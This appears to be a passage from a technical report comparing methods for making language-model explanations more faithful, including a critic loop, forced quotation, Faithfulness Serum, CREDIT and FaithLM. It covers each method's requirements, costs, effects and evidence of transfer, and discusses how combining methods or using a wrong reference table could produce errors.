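As in the critic loop, the same score guides the revisions and measures the improvement. Hints are also a problem because experiments by Alon and colleagues show that a hint alone often changes a model's answer, so a contrary hint about an unimportant factor could shift a prediction too. Chuang and colleagues argue mathematically that their score is a sound estimate of faithfulness, but a model easily swayed by hints would be a hard test for it. They also found that the revised explanations were closer to those written by people, which is evidence of plausibility.

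### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they require and in how widely researchers have tested them:

| Remedy | Access to the model | Extra computation | Effect on the text | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic loop | Text only | Up to three checks and two rewrites | Clearer rankings; advice on style brings errors back | Five models and five datasets; weaker with more features |
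| Forced quotation | Scores for each next word | About twice the time per answer, more for long documents | Little change in fluency | Three small models; medical, general and aerospace questions |
| Faithfulness Serum | Internal attention and relevance scores | One backward pass; about seven attempts in the adaptive version | Repetition when α is high | Two small models; five question sets for one of them, with some losses |
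| CREDIT | Ability to train the model | Reruns and training beforehand, none afterward | Changes mainly the final line | Partial for new kinds of information; none for system-prompt notes |
| FaithLM | Designed for any model | Repeated tests and revisions | Closer to human explanations | Three datasets and several models |

A company that uses a commercial model through an online service can usually run a critic loop but can't change the model's attention, so forced quotation and Faithfulness Serum mostly suit organizations that run open models themselves. CREDIT adds a line that names a source but doesn't explain how that source affected the answer, while Faithfulness Serum changes the whole explanation but leaves many more omissions.

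Some of these methods could probably be combined. A document system could force exact quotations and also add a final line, as in CREDIT, on whether the answer depended on the passage. None of these studies tested such a combination, and the final line could be wrong even when every quotation is exact.

Faithfulness Serum, CREDIT and FaithLM all concern a model that explains its own answer, so a bank can't use them to find out why a separate risk model refused a loan. To make that explanation more faithful, the bank has to improve the table. The table's accuracy matters more with a critic loop. If the table has a wrong sign and the writer model happens to give the right direction, the loop will flag the true statement as an error and have the writer replace it with a false one.
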